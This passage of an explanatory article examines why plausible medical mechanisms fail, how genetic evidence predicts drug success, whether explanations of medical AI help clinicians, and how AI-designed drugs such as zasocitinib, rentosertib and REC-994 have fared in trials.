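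Doctors didn't need an explanation to stop prescribing these drugs to such patients, but one might have helped them decide who else was at risk. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors went on to avoid flecainide in people with many other heart conditions, although everyone in the trial had had a heart attack. Knowing how flecainide killed patients in the trial would help doctors judge whether it would harm someone with, say, a thickened heart muscle.

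### Radical surgery and vitamin pills

For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer with a radical mastectomy, which removes the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes in the armpit. They believed the cancer spread outwards from the breast in an orderly way, so removing more tissue would make it less likely to return.

In 1971, researchers began a trial comparing this operation with less extensive surgery. They randomly assigned 1,079 women whose lymph nodes seemed free of cancer to a radical mastectomy, removal of the breast followed by radiation, or removal of the breast alone, with the nodes taken out later only if cancer appeared in them. Another 586 women, whose nodes already seemed cancerous, had either the radical operation or removal of the breast followed by radiation. *Twenty-five-year follow-up of a randomized trial comparing radical mastectomy,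 total mastectomy* (2002) reported no significant difference in survival. Among women whose nodes seemed clear, the death rate after removal of the breast alone was 1.03 times the rate after the radical operation (95 per cent confidence interval 0.87 to 1.23). The trial couldn't rule out a difference of a few percentage points, but it found no sign of the advantage that had justified the larger operation for decades. It also tested the theory behind that operation, because leaving hidden cancer in the nodes at first did not clearly shorten women's lives.

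Both theory and observation supported giving vitamin pills to smokers. Beta carotene, a pigment in many vegetables, is an antioxidant that can neutralise some of the reactive molecules that damage cells. *Risk factors for lung cancer and for intervention effects in CARET* (Omenn and Barnhart, 1996) reports that people who ate more fruit and vegetables, or had more beta carotene in their blood, got lung cancer less often. In the CARET trial, 18,314 smokers, former smokers and asbestos workers took either beta carotene with vitamin A or a placebo. *Effects of a combination of beta carotene and vitamin A* reports that the pills raised the risk of lung cancer by 28 per cent and the risk of death from any cause by 17 per cent. The researchers stopped the trial 21 months early. A Finnish trial of beta carotene in 29,133 male smokers had very similar results.

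CARET is weaker evidence against reasoning from mechanisms than the arrhythmia trial, because the observational studies were misleading too. People who eat a lot of vegetables differ from other people in many ways, some of which may have protected them.

### Plausible stories and tested mechanisms

In all three cases, people had good evidence for part of the story and assumed the rest.

| Treatment | What people had observed | What they assumed |
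|---|---|---|
| Encainide and flecainide | The drugs suppress extra heartbeats | Suppressing extra heartbeats prevents deaths |
| Radical mastectomy | Breast cancer can spread to nearby lymph nodes | Removing the nodes and muscles at once prolongs life |
| Beta carotene | People with more of it in their blood get less lung cancer | Taking more of it prevents lung cancer |

A theory with many steps can easily be wrong even if each step is likely to be right. If a theory has five independent steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. Even if all five are right, the drug may still do harm in a way the theory doesn't cover.

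To test a proposed mechanism, researchers have to change something at each step and check that the next step responds as predicted. They can often do this in a laboratory for the early steps, such as a drug blocking an enzyme. The last step, from a change in the body to a longer or better life, is much harder to test without a trial in people.

Human genetics sometimes offers a substitute. A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random, so people who inherit a broken copy are a little like patients randomly assigned to a drug that blocks the gene's product. For example, the protein PCSK9 raises LDL, or "bad", cholesterol. In 2006, American researchers reported that Black participants in a long-running study who had inherited a broken copy of its gene had 28 per cent less LDL cholesterol and 88 per cent less coronary heart disease. This suggested that blocking PCSK9 would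 prevent heart attacks.

It did, but by much less than 88 per cent. In a trial of 27,564 patients published in 2017, a drug that blocks PCSK9 reduced heart attacks, strokes and similar events by 15 per cent over about two years. One likely reason for the gap is that people with the disabled gene have had low cholesterol since birth. Researchers could correctly predict from the genetic evidence that the drug would help, but they still needed a trial to find out how much.

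### Drugs whose targets have genetic support

Critics of reasoning from mechanisms cite the arrhythmia drugs, the mastectomy and CARET because they went wrong, and defenders cite PCSK9 because it went right. To learn how much understanding a drug's mechanism usually helps, we need to count the successes and failures of many drugs.

Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, did this for drugs with genetic evidence behind them. From a commercial database of drug development since 2000, they extracted 29,476 pairs, each consisting of a drug's target and the disease it was meant to treat. They counted a pair as having genetic support if variation in the target's gene was linked to that disease or a very similar one, which was true of 7.3 per cent of pairs. They then calculated the relative success of the supported pairs:

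*relative success = (share of supported pairs that succeed) / (share of unsupported pairs that succeed)*

Drugs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase 1 to the market as drugs without it. If about 10 per cent of all drugs succeed, roughly 23 per cent of those with genetic support would succeed, compared with 9 per cent of the rest. The ratio was 3.7 when the evidence came from diseases that a single faulty gene can cause, probably in part because researchers can be surer they have the right gene. It was above 3 for blood, metabolic, respiratory and hormonal diseases, and lower in most other fields. Genetic support mattered most in phases 2 and 3, when researchers test whether a drug works.

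The figure of 2.6 warrants caution because it depends on the data used. Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*, reproduced it almost exactly with the same data, but got only about 1.5 when they pooled several public databases. The drop is partly arithmetical, because the pooled data cover many more diseases for each drug and count far more pairs as successes. If 36 per cent of unsupported pairs succeed, for instance, relative success can't exceed 2.8 even if every supported pair succeeds. With a single, carefully curated public source, Kostiuk and colleagues got 2.9.

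Another problem is that the studies are retrospective. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* points out that the early ones didn't single out drugs developed because of genetic evidence, so they don't show how much better companies would do by starting from it. But King, Davis and Degner (2019) found in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* that genetic evidence predicted later successes for single-gene diseases.

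Genetic support shows that a target matters in a disease, but often not how. A computer could use it to rank drugs without anyone understanding the biology. So these studies support choosing targets backed by evidence from humans more than they support the value of understanding in general.

Genetic evidence also adds much less after a successful trial than before one. Suppose that 25 per cent of the drugs entering phase 3 work, that the trial detects 90 per cent of those, and that 2.5 per cent of the rest pass by luck. A drug that passes then has a 92 per cent chance of working. In Minikel and colleagues' data, drugs with genetic support are about 1.28 times as likely to get from phase 3 to the market. If that is entirely because more of the supported drugs work, a supported drug that passes has a 95 per cent chance of working. For drug K, whose result was far too strong to be luck, the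 gain would be close to zero.

### Whom a drug will help or harm

Understanding can be worth much more when doctors decide which patients should take a drug. Cystic fibrosis, which clogs the lungs with thick mucus, results from faults in a channel that lets chloride pass out of cells. In some patients, the channel reaches the cell's surface but stays shut. In most, the cell misfolds the channel, and little of it reaches the surface. The drug ivacaftor holds the channel open, so scientists expected it to help mainly patients whose channels were in place but shut.

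Trials confirmed this. In patients with the most common mutation that keeps the channel shut, ivacaftor improved a standard measure of lung function by about ten percentage points compared with placebo. In patients with two copies of the most common misfolding mutation, it made almost no difference. The FDA approved ivacaftor in 2012 and extended the approval to 23 more mutations in 2017, relying largely on tests of cells that carried them. Some of these mutations are too rare for researchers to have found enough patients for an ordinary trial. The FDA could trust the cell tests because earlier trials had shown that patients tended to improve when their type of channel responded in the laboratory.

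Knowing how a drug works can also help researchers predict danger. Terfenadine was a popular hay fever drug that a liver enzyme quickly turned into a harmless, effective compound. In 1990, doctors described a woman who developed a life-threatening heart rhythm after taking it with ketoconazole, a drug for fungal infections. Researchers worked out that ketoconazole blocks the enzyme, so terfenadine builds up in the blood and blocks hERG, a potassium channel that helps the heart reset after each beat. They could then predict that other drugs that block the enzyme would be dangerous with terfenadine, without waiting for each combination to harm someone.

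Companies now test new drugs for their effect on hERG. Lane and Tinker think this screening has kept dangerous drugs off the market but also raises many false alarms, because a drug's effects on other channels can cancel out the risk. Companies can therefore abandon drugs that would have been safe. Even when scientists know a mechanism well, a laboratory result can justify caution without justifying a drug's rejection.

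### The pneumonia model

Another question is whether people can usefully check an AI system's reasons for recommending a treatment. The standard example is a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk.

In the 1990s, American researchers trained several programs on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate was a neural network. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it rated the one who died as higher risk 86 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

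Another program, trained to produce rules that people could read, learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors knew this was wrong as medical advice, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. The researchers feared that the neural network had learned the same pattern, along with others that nobody would notice, and decided not to use the network on patients.

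In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model whose parts people could inspect separately. It had roughly this form:

*log-odds of death = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …*

Each *f* is a curve that shows how much one factor raises or lowers the risk, and a few extra terms cover pairs of factors. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did a history of chest pain or heart disease, probably because these patients also get care sooner. Doctors could see these terms and correct them. Caruana and colleagues reported that the model was about as accurate as the best opaque methods they compared it with, so hospitals might not have to give up accuracy to use a model they can inspect.

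London, who argues that doctors should judge AI systems by careful tests instead of explanations, thinks people draw the wrong lesson from this case. The model predicted who would die under the usual care, and patients with asthma really were less likely to die under that care. It could have helped find patients who needed more than the usual care, and became dangerous only if a hospital used it to decide who could have less. The records couldn't be used to decide that for any patient, because they lacked enough detail about the treatment each one had received. With better information on treatment, London says, even a simple program would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care.

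London takes this as a reason to use a system only for tasks on which people have tested it. He also warns that a readable model can mislead doctors. If they see that a factor lowers the predicted risk, they may assume it protects patients, when the model has found only an association.

London is right that the mistake lay in the proposed use, but people noticed it by reading a model's rules, and a trial might not have revealed it. Suppose a hospital system has 10,000 pneumonia patients, 500 of them with asthma. With intensive care, 25 of the 500 die. If doctors follow the model and send patients with asthma home, 100 die. Suppose the model also sorts the other 9,500 patients better than doctors do, and this saves 150 lives. A trial would show 75 fewer deaths overall, and the model would seem a success, even though following it caused 75 more deaths among patients with asthma. Researchers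 could discover this by analysing those patients separately, but they would need a reason to look at asthma.

Doctors can also miss mistakes when they inspect a model. The asthma rule stood out because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. If the model had made a similar mistake about a blood test whose role nobody understood, doctors could have looked at the curve and seen nothing wrong.

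### When an explanation misdescribes the model

Caruana's model is readable because its parts are the calculation itself. When a system is opaque, engineers often add a second program to explain its answers afterward. In 2021, Boris Babic and colleagues warned in *Science* that such explanations can give doctors a false sense of understanding. The second program typically looks for a simple rule that gives roughly the same answers as the opaque system, but that system may have reached its answers in a completely different way.

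Suppose an opaque dosing policy cuts the dose for patients who take a certain diuretic, a drug that makes people pass more urine. Out of 1,000 patients, 200 take the diuretic, and 180 of them are over 75. Only 30 of the other 800 are over 75. The second program's output suggests that the policy cuts the dose for patients over 75. Although the policy doesn't use age, this explanation matches its decisions for 95 per cent of patients, made up of 180 of the patients whose dose it cuts and 770 of those whose dose it doesn't.

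A doctor who believed the explanation would be wrong about the other 50 patients. She might also override the policy in the wrong cases. For example, she might restore the full dose for a vigorous 78-year-old on the diuretic because he seemed young for his age, even though the real reason for the lower dose still applied.

Hatherley and colleagues add that even an accurate explanation may not justify the system's conclusion. If a program highlights the part of a breast scan that led it to predict cancer, a doctor who disagrees with the prediction still doesn't learn why she should change her mind.

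How much such an explanation helps may depend on the type of data. Cinà and colleagues point out that a single pixel in a scan means nothing by itself. If a program highlights an area that contains a kidney, nobody can tell whether the AI system recognised the kidney or responded to something else there. An item in a medical record, such as a glucose level, has a clear meaning, so a doctor who learns that it drove a prediction can at least consider whether that makes sense.

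*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, in the Hastings Center Report, accepts that these explanations only approximate an opaque system. It argues that they can still help people understand how the system behaves, make doctors who work with it more accurate, and help them justify their decisions. In the diuretic example, the age rule would correctly predict what the policy does for 95 patients in 100. That might be enough to warn staff that older patients usually get smaller doses, but not to explain one patient's dose to her.

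The claim about accuracy is one that researchers can test, by comparing doctors who see explanations with doctors who don't.

### How well people think they understand doctors

Some of the demand for explanations may come from people's belief that they already understand human doctors. Romain Cadario and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 2,296 people. In one, they asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, their understanding of how a doctor or an algorithm examines a skin scan for cancer. The average was 5.1 for doctors and 4.0 for algorithms. After participants had to describe the process step by step, the averages fell to 4.5 and 3.8. Trying to explain what a doctor does had shown many of them that they knew less than they had thought.

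In another experiment, some participants saw a simple diagram of how a doctor or an algorithm compares a mole with others known to be harmless or cancerous. The gap in claimed understanding almost disappeared, and people became about as willing to use the algorithm as the doctor. Cadario and colleagues also ran online advertisements for a real skin cancer app. When the advertisement said that the algorithm compares a mole's shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles, 6.4 per cent of people who saw it clicked, compared with 3.3 per cent for a version without this detail.

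These experiments support London's point that people hold AI to a standard that doctors don't meet. But the participants were members of the public, and a doctor knows more about how her colleagues think. The advertisement is also slightly worrying, because a small change of wording nearly doubled the clicks without giving people any information about how often the app is right.

### Clinicians who follow wrong advice

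Doctors can also feel they have checked an AI system's advice when they have missed its mistakes. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Without help, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. They then saw predictions from a reasonably accurate AI model for some cases and from a deliberately biased model for others, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Some clinicians also saw heat maps for these predictions.

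| AI advice | Change in clinicians' accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 |
| Accurate model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps for the biased models sometimes highlighted areas unrelated to the lungs, which should have been a warning. But clinicians who saw them did only 2.3 points better than those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the experiment offers slight support for the claim that explanations make doctors more accurate, and hardly any evidence that they let doctors catch a bad model.

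Experience helps people catch wrong AI suggestions, but not reliably. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, also in 2023, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms (breast X-rays) alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When a suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the most experienced were right 46 per cent of the time and the least experienced 20 per cent.

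Training doctors to use AI may not solve the problem either. In a 2025 preprint, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training. All could consult a language model's answers while working through six cases. Doctors given error-free answers scored 85 per cent, while those given answers with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73 per cent.

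None of these doctors were treating real patients, and the researchers planted more errors than a hospital would accept from an AI system. In a hospital, doctors can also order another test or ask a colleague. Still, these results suggest that a doctor's signature on an AI recommendation is a weak safeguard if she saw the recommendation before making up her own mind. A hospital could ask doctors to record their own decision before looking at the AI system's, though this would take longer.

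The results also support the FDA's advice to test how well a model and its users perform together. A test of the model's answers alone would miss any harm from misplaced trust.

### A mechanism that AI proposed and people tested

People don't have to take an AI system's explanation on trust if it is a claim about the body or bacteria that they can test in a laboratory. A recent example involves the antibiotic enterololin, which researchers led by Jon Stokes at McMaster University in Canada described in 2025.

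The researchers were looking for a drug against a type of *E. coli* common in people with inflammatory bowel disease. Ordinary antibiotics also kill many harmless gut bacteria, which can make matters worse. The researchers first tested about 11,000 molecules to see which stopped the *E. coli* from growing, then narrowed the list to enterololin using features such as the molecules' size and what chemists already knew about them, according to *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials*. Unlike drug K, enterololin came from laboratory screening, and the researchers used AI to work out how it killed bacteria.

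They used DiffDock, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that predicts how a small molecule will fit against a protein. In less than two minutes, it predicted that enterololin attaches to LolCDE, a group of proteins that *E. coli* needs to build its outer membrane. LolCDE moves certain fatty proteins out of the inner membrane so they can travel to the outer one. If enterololin blocks it, the bacteria can't maintain their outer membrane, and they die.

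The researchers then did experiments that could have proved this wrong. They exposed *E. coli* to enterololin until resistant bacteria appeared, then read the DNA of those bacteria. Most of the mutations were in *lolC* and *lolE*, the genes for two of the proteins in the group. Resistance would be unlikely to arise there if enterololin worked in some unrelated way. The researchers also measured which genes the bacteria switched on or off when exposed to the drug, and used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to make bacteria produce less of the suspected target. Both experiments pointed to the same transport system.

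None of these experiments would have been conclusive alone. Bacteria can become resistant through mutations in genes that a drug doesn't act on, for example by pumping the drug out, and a drug can indirectly change the activity of hundreds of genes. But all three experiments pointed to the proteins that DiffDock had predicted, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Stokes estimated that the work on the mechanism took about six months and cost $60,000, whereas such studies can take two years and cost $2 million.

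Enterololin also suppressed the infection in mice when the researchers combined it with a second compound that helps drugs enter the bacteria, and it left most of the animals' other gut bacteria alone. Nobody yet knows whether it will help people. Chemists had already found that the same molecule blocks Bub1, an enzyme that helps human cells separate their chromosomes when they divide. Enterololin did little damage to mammalian cells in the laboratory, but researchers can't tell from how it kills *E. coli* what months of treatment would do to a patient.

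An AI system could propose a mechanism for drug K in the same way. Researchers could test it by giving the pill to mice with kidney disease, some of which had the suspected protein removed, since they couldn't wait for resistant patients to appear. If the pill protected only the mice with the protein, that would be good evidence that it works through the protein, even if nobody could explain why the AI system had suggested it.

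## How AI-designed drugs have fared in human trials

Drug K is imaginary, but researchers have tested several real drugs that AI systems helped find or design. A psoriasis pill did very well in large trials, though people disagree about how much AI contributed. A pill for scarred lungs did well in a small trial and entered phase 3 in September 2026. Several others failed. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), no drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval as of October 2026.

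### What counts as "AI-designed"

AI can help choose a target, usually a protein, for a drug to act on. It can also design the molecule or predict how a molecule will behave in the body. Companies use the label "AI-designed" for drugs developed with AI at any of these steps, and there is no agreed standard for how much AI use qualifies.

| Drug | Disease | Where AI came in |
|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Choosing among possible molecules, alongside simulations based on physics |
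| Rentosertib | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs | Choosing the target and designing the molecule |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Improving an antibody against a known target |
| VRG50635 | ALS, which destroys the nerve cells that control muscles | Choosing the target |
| REC-994 | Cerebral cavernous malformation, which causes leaky blood vessels in the brain | Matching an existing compound to the disease |

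The main dispute is over whether zasocitinib, which the American company Nimbus Therapeutics discovered and the Japanese company Takeda now owns, counts as AI-designed. The trade press often credits AI, as in BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* and Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*. But Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use" for a compound his company identified in 2020. Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds using both machine learning and physics-based simulation. Its partner, the software company Schrödinger, credits physics in *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor*.

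The central method was free energy perturbation, which estimates how much more tightly one molecule binds to a protein than a similar one does. Suppose chemists know how tightly molecule A binds and wonder whether to make molecule B. A program gradually turns A into B twice, once inside the protein and once in water, and calculates the change in free energy, *ΔG*, each time. The difference between the two is:

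*ΔΔG = ΔG(A→B in the protein) − ΔG(A→B in water)*

If the result is negative, B should bind more tightly than A. At body temperature, a difference of 1.4 kilocalories per mole makes the binding about ten times as tight. The program bases its calculation on the forces between atoms, so chemists can often see why B binds more tightly, for example because it fills a gap that A left empty. Zasocitinib is therefore a poor example of a drug from an opaque system.

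The record of AI-designed drugs depends on which drugs get that label, though. If the FDA approves zasocitinib, people will disagree about whether AI has produced its first approved drug. Companies that buy finished drug candidates seem less interested in the label. Ren Feng, co-chief executive of the AI drug company Insilico Medicine, says in City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) that such buyers look at a drug's efficacy and safety and don't care whether AI or people made it.

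### Zasocitinib

Psoriasis is a disease in which the immune system makes skin cells multiply too fast, leaving itchy, scaly patches. Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, an enzyme inside immune cells that passes on signals for inflammation.

Takeda tested it in two double-blind phase 3 trials, with 693 and 1,108 patients. Patients took zasocitinib, a placebo or apremilast, an older psoriasis pill. Takeda reports these results after 16 weeks:

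| Outcome | Zasocitinib | Apremilast | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or almost clear skin, first trial | 71% | 32% | 11% |
| Clear or almost clear skin, second trial | 69% | 30% | 13% |
| Completely clear skin, first trial | 33% | 3% | 0.7% |
| Completely clear skin, second trial | 25% | 4% | 1% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance, and the two trials had very similar results. Patients can also see the outcome for themselves, so there is little worry about a misleading surrogate endpoint.

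In a third trial, zasocitinib then beat deucravacitinib (sold as Sotyktu), which also blocks TYK2. After 16 weeks, 36.5 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9 per cent on deucravacitinib, according to Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*. Because both drugs block the same enzyme, nobody could have predicted the size of the difference from the mechanism alone. BioPharma Dive reports that Nimbus had long argued that its molecule was more selective, which would let doctors safely use higher doses. The trial result fits that argument but doesn't prove that selectivity is the reason.

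Takeda describes zasocitinib as generally well tolerated, and the most common problems were colds, other infections of the nose and throat, and acne. But Takeda reports that 3.0 per cent of patients on the drug had a serious adverse event within 16 weeks, compared with under 1 per cent on placebo and 1.5 per cent on apremilast. Some of these events may have had nothing to do with the drug, and reviewers will want to know what they were.

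Takeda has also enrolled about 2,100 people in a long-term safety study with no placebo group. By the rule of three, a harm that none of them suffered could still affect as many as one patient in 700.

The FDA accepted Takeda's application in September 2026 and gave it priority review. *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (pharmaphorum, 2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the expected decision date. The FDA had not announced a decision by December, and the EMA was also reviewing the drug.

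### How AI chose rentosertib

AI played a much larger part in developing rentosertib, Insilico's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs for unknown reasons. Patients survive an average of only three to four years after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, an account from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital that led the drug's first trial in patients. Existing drugs can slow the scarring but can't stop or reverse it.

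To find a drug target, Insilico's scientists used PandaOmics, a program trained on genetic and other data from patients with scarred lungs, and on text such as research papers and trial results. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* explains that the training data stopped at a fixed date, so the model had to learn to predict promising targets from what people knew at the time. The program ranked the candidates, and the scientists filtered them by criteria they had chosen themselves. They wanted a protein from a certain family, new enough to lead to a patent and with a shape that a small molecule could block. They picked TNIK, an enzyme that helps to pass on signals for scarring, from the shortlist.

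A second AI system generated molecules to block TNIK. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the scientists already had the structure of a part of TNIK called the hinge region. The system proposed molecules that could form a hydrogen bond with one amino acid there and had an oily section to fill a deep pocket nearby. Insilico says in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that it took about 18 months to get from the search for a target to a molecule ready for formal safety tests. The drug reduced scarring in animals, and 78 healthy volunteers took part in a first safety trial.

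People disagree about how original the choice of TNIK was. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the lead investigator of the patient trial says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before, but *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* calls it a "well-characterized target". They may both be right, because cancer researchers had studied TNIK for years and knew its structure, even if they didn't know its role in the lungs.

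### What the rentosertib trial found

Zuojun Xu and colleagues published the first results in patients in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. They randomly assigned 71 people with IPF, at 22 hospitals in China, to a placebo (17 patients) or to one of three regimens (18 patients each): 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, or 60 mg once a day. The double-blind trial lasted 12 weeks, and patients continued with their usual medicines.

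The trial mainly tested safety. Twelve of the 17 patients on placebo had at least one adverse event, compared with 13 of 18 on the lowest dose and 15 of 18 on each of the other doses. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common side effects that led patients to stop taking the drug. Some patients also had low potassium. A trial this small could easily miss a serious harm that affects one patient in 20, because there is a 40 per cent chance that nobody in a group of 18 would have it.

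The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can force out after a deep breath. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives these averages for the highest single dose and the placebo:

| Group | Average change after 12 weeks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 60 mg once a day | +98.4 ml | +10.9 to +185.9 ml |
| Placebo | −20.3 ml | −116.1 to +75.6 ml |

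An increase in lung function is remarkable in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that normally only gets worse. BiopharmaTrend's *AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor Shows Lung Function Gains in IPF* (2025) reports that the results also tended to improve with the dose, as we would expect from a drug that works.

But the difference between the two groups is less certain than the averages suggest. It comes to 118.7 ml, and we can roughly combine the two intervals by taking half the width of each:

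*118.7 ± √(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 118.7 ± 130 ml*

The true effect could plausibly range from about 10 ml worse than placebo to about 250 ml better. The researchers also tested three regimens, and even if none worked, the best of the three would often look better than placebo by chance. When Insilico first announced the results in November 2024, it gave the average decline on placebo as 62.3 ml, three times the figure later published.

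Twelve weeks is also very short for this disease. An untreated patient typically loses about 200 ml of lung capacity in a year, or about 46 ml in 12 weeks, and the confidence interval for the placebo group is four times as wide as that 12-week loss. A 12-week trial can't show whether a gain will last or whether patients will live longer. The data on quality of life were largely inconclusive, although patients on 60 mg once a day reported some improvement in their coughing.

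Another IPF drug shows how such a result can mislead. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that patients lost less lung capacity after 12 weeks on bexotegrast, and that higher doses seemed to help more. The company, Pliant Therapeutics, then began a much larger trial, planned to last a year, but stopped it in 2025 because patients on the drug had more problems with their lung disease than patients on placebo. AI played no part in this failure, so it is a reason for caution about any IPF drug with only 12 weeks of results.

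### The phase 3 trial

The first patient in rentosertib's phase 3 trial received a dose in September 2026. The trial will randomly assign 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites to treatment for 52 weeks, according to City News Service. The main endpoint is the decline in lung capacity, and the trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results.

The trial should be large enough to detect a worthwhile effect. If half the patients take the drug, and the yearly change in lung capacity varies between patients with a standard deviation of 300 ml, the trial would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 95 ml a year between the groups. An existing drug, nintedanib, reduced the yearly loss of lung capacity by roughly 110 ml in its trials.

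Even a good result would leave some questions unanswered. Xu and colleagues called for trials in more varied patients from around the world, but this one takes place only in China. Lung capacity is also a surrogate for survival, and 320 patients are probably too few to show whether the drug prevents deaths. The FDA could approve rentosertib based on lung capacity, as it has other IPF drugs, but would probably want data from patients outside China.

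GB-0895, the asthma antibody, is also in phase 3. Its developer, Generate Biomedicines, plans two trials of 786 people each and expects results in late 2028 or early 2029.

### Two drugs that failed

Verge Genomics, a company in California, used AI to compare nerve tissue from people who had died of ALS with tissue from people who hadn't. The analysis pointed to PIKfyve, an enzyme that helps cells sort and recycle their contents. Verge predicted that blocking PIKfyve would help nerve cells get rid of toxic proteins and so survive longer, and it developed a drug called VRG50635 to block the enzyme. Laboratory studies supported the idea. But Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that the drug showed no sign of helping patients and failed to move beyond an early-stage trial.

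The failure doesn't show which part of the prediction was wrong. PIKfyve may not matter much in ALS, blocking it may help only before symptoms begin, or too little of the drug may have reached the nervous system. If PIKfyve was the wrong target, the AI's analysis misled the company, but if the dose was too low, the analysis may have been right.

Researchers found REC-994 by testing compounds on cells, without first choosing a molecular target. The disease it was meant to treat, cerebral cavernous malformation, can cause seizures and bleeding in the brain, and often results from a fault in one of three genes. Researchers in Utah, some of whom founded the company Recursion, switched off one of these genes in human blood vessel cells, which made the cells look abnormal under a microscope. They then tested about 2,100 known compounds on the cells, one at a time, and used software to find those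 that made the cells look healthy again. One of the best was tempol, which neutralises a reactive form of oxygen and also reduced the number of damaged vessels in mice. Recursion developed tempol as REC-994.

In Recursion's phase 2 trial, 62 patients took one of two doses or a placebo for a year. The trial met its main goal of showing that the drug was safe enough. Brain scans showed that the damaged areas had shrunk in half the patients on the higher dose, compared with 28 per cent of those on placebo. With about 20 patients in each group, that is a difference of four or five people, which could easily be chance. Neither patients nor doctors reported any clear improvement. The trend on the scans did not hold up with longer follow-up, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

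REC-994 passed tests in human cells and mice and, arguably, an early test on a surrogate measure in patients, but longer follow-up showed that it wasn't working. The biophysicist Michael Levitt, who won a Nobel prize for computer models of chemistry, told an audience in Shanghai in 2026 that there are good models of atoms and proteins but not of patients. Even when an AI system accurately predicts what a compound will do to a cell, the compound may not help patients.

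AIAIAI.FYI's tracker mentions two earlier AI candidates that also failed, one in phase 1 and one in phase 2a. *AI in Drug Discovery* describes several more that companies shelved in 2025, and quotes Brendan Frey, founder of the AI company Deep Genomics, as saying the field had seen "failure after failure". Most drugs that people design fail too, so a list of failures can't show whether AI does better or worse.

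### A prediction that held up

AI has had a clearer success with an existing drug. In February 2020, researchers at the London company BenevolentAI searched a database that AI had built from medical papers, and proposed that baricitinib, an arthritis pill, might help people with COVID. They expected it to calm dangerous inflammation and make it harder for the virus to enter cells.

The largest trial, RECOVERY, randomly assigned more than 8,000 hospital patients in Britain to usual care with or without baricitinib. Within 28 days, 12 per cent of those on the drug had died, compared with 14 per cent of the rest. In May 2022 the FDA approved baricitinib for adults in hospital with COVID. Chemists had designed the drug years earlier and AI proposed only the new use, so it doesn't count as an approved AI-designed drug.

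The trial showed that the drug saved lives, as predicted, but not whether it worked in both of the predicted ways. Tocilizumab, another drug that calms inflammation, also reduced deaths from COVID, so calming inflammation probably explains most of the benefit, and the other predicted effect may not be real.

### Success rates by phase

Madura Jayatunga of the Boston Consulting Group and colleagues published the best-known count in 2024. They calculated how many drugs from companies built around AI had succeeded in each completed trial phase.

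| Phase | Drugs that completed it | Succeeded | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 21 (88%) | 68 to 97% |
| 2 | 10 | 4 (40%) | 12 to 74% |

One analysis reported that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-designed drugs succeeded in phase 1, well above the industry average. According to the FDA's public guide, about 70 per cent of drugs move on from phase 1 and about 33 per cent from phase 2. The phase 2 rate for AI-designed drugs was slightly higher, at 40 per cent, but it is based on ten drugs, and one more failure would have lowered it to 30 per cent.

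It makes sense that AI would help more in phase 1. Researchers mostly test safety and absorption in this phase, and both depend heavily on the molecule's chemistry, which AI systems can learn about from data on thousands of older molecules. In phase 2, success also depends on whether the target drives the disease, and there is much less data about that.

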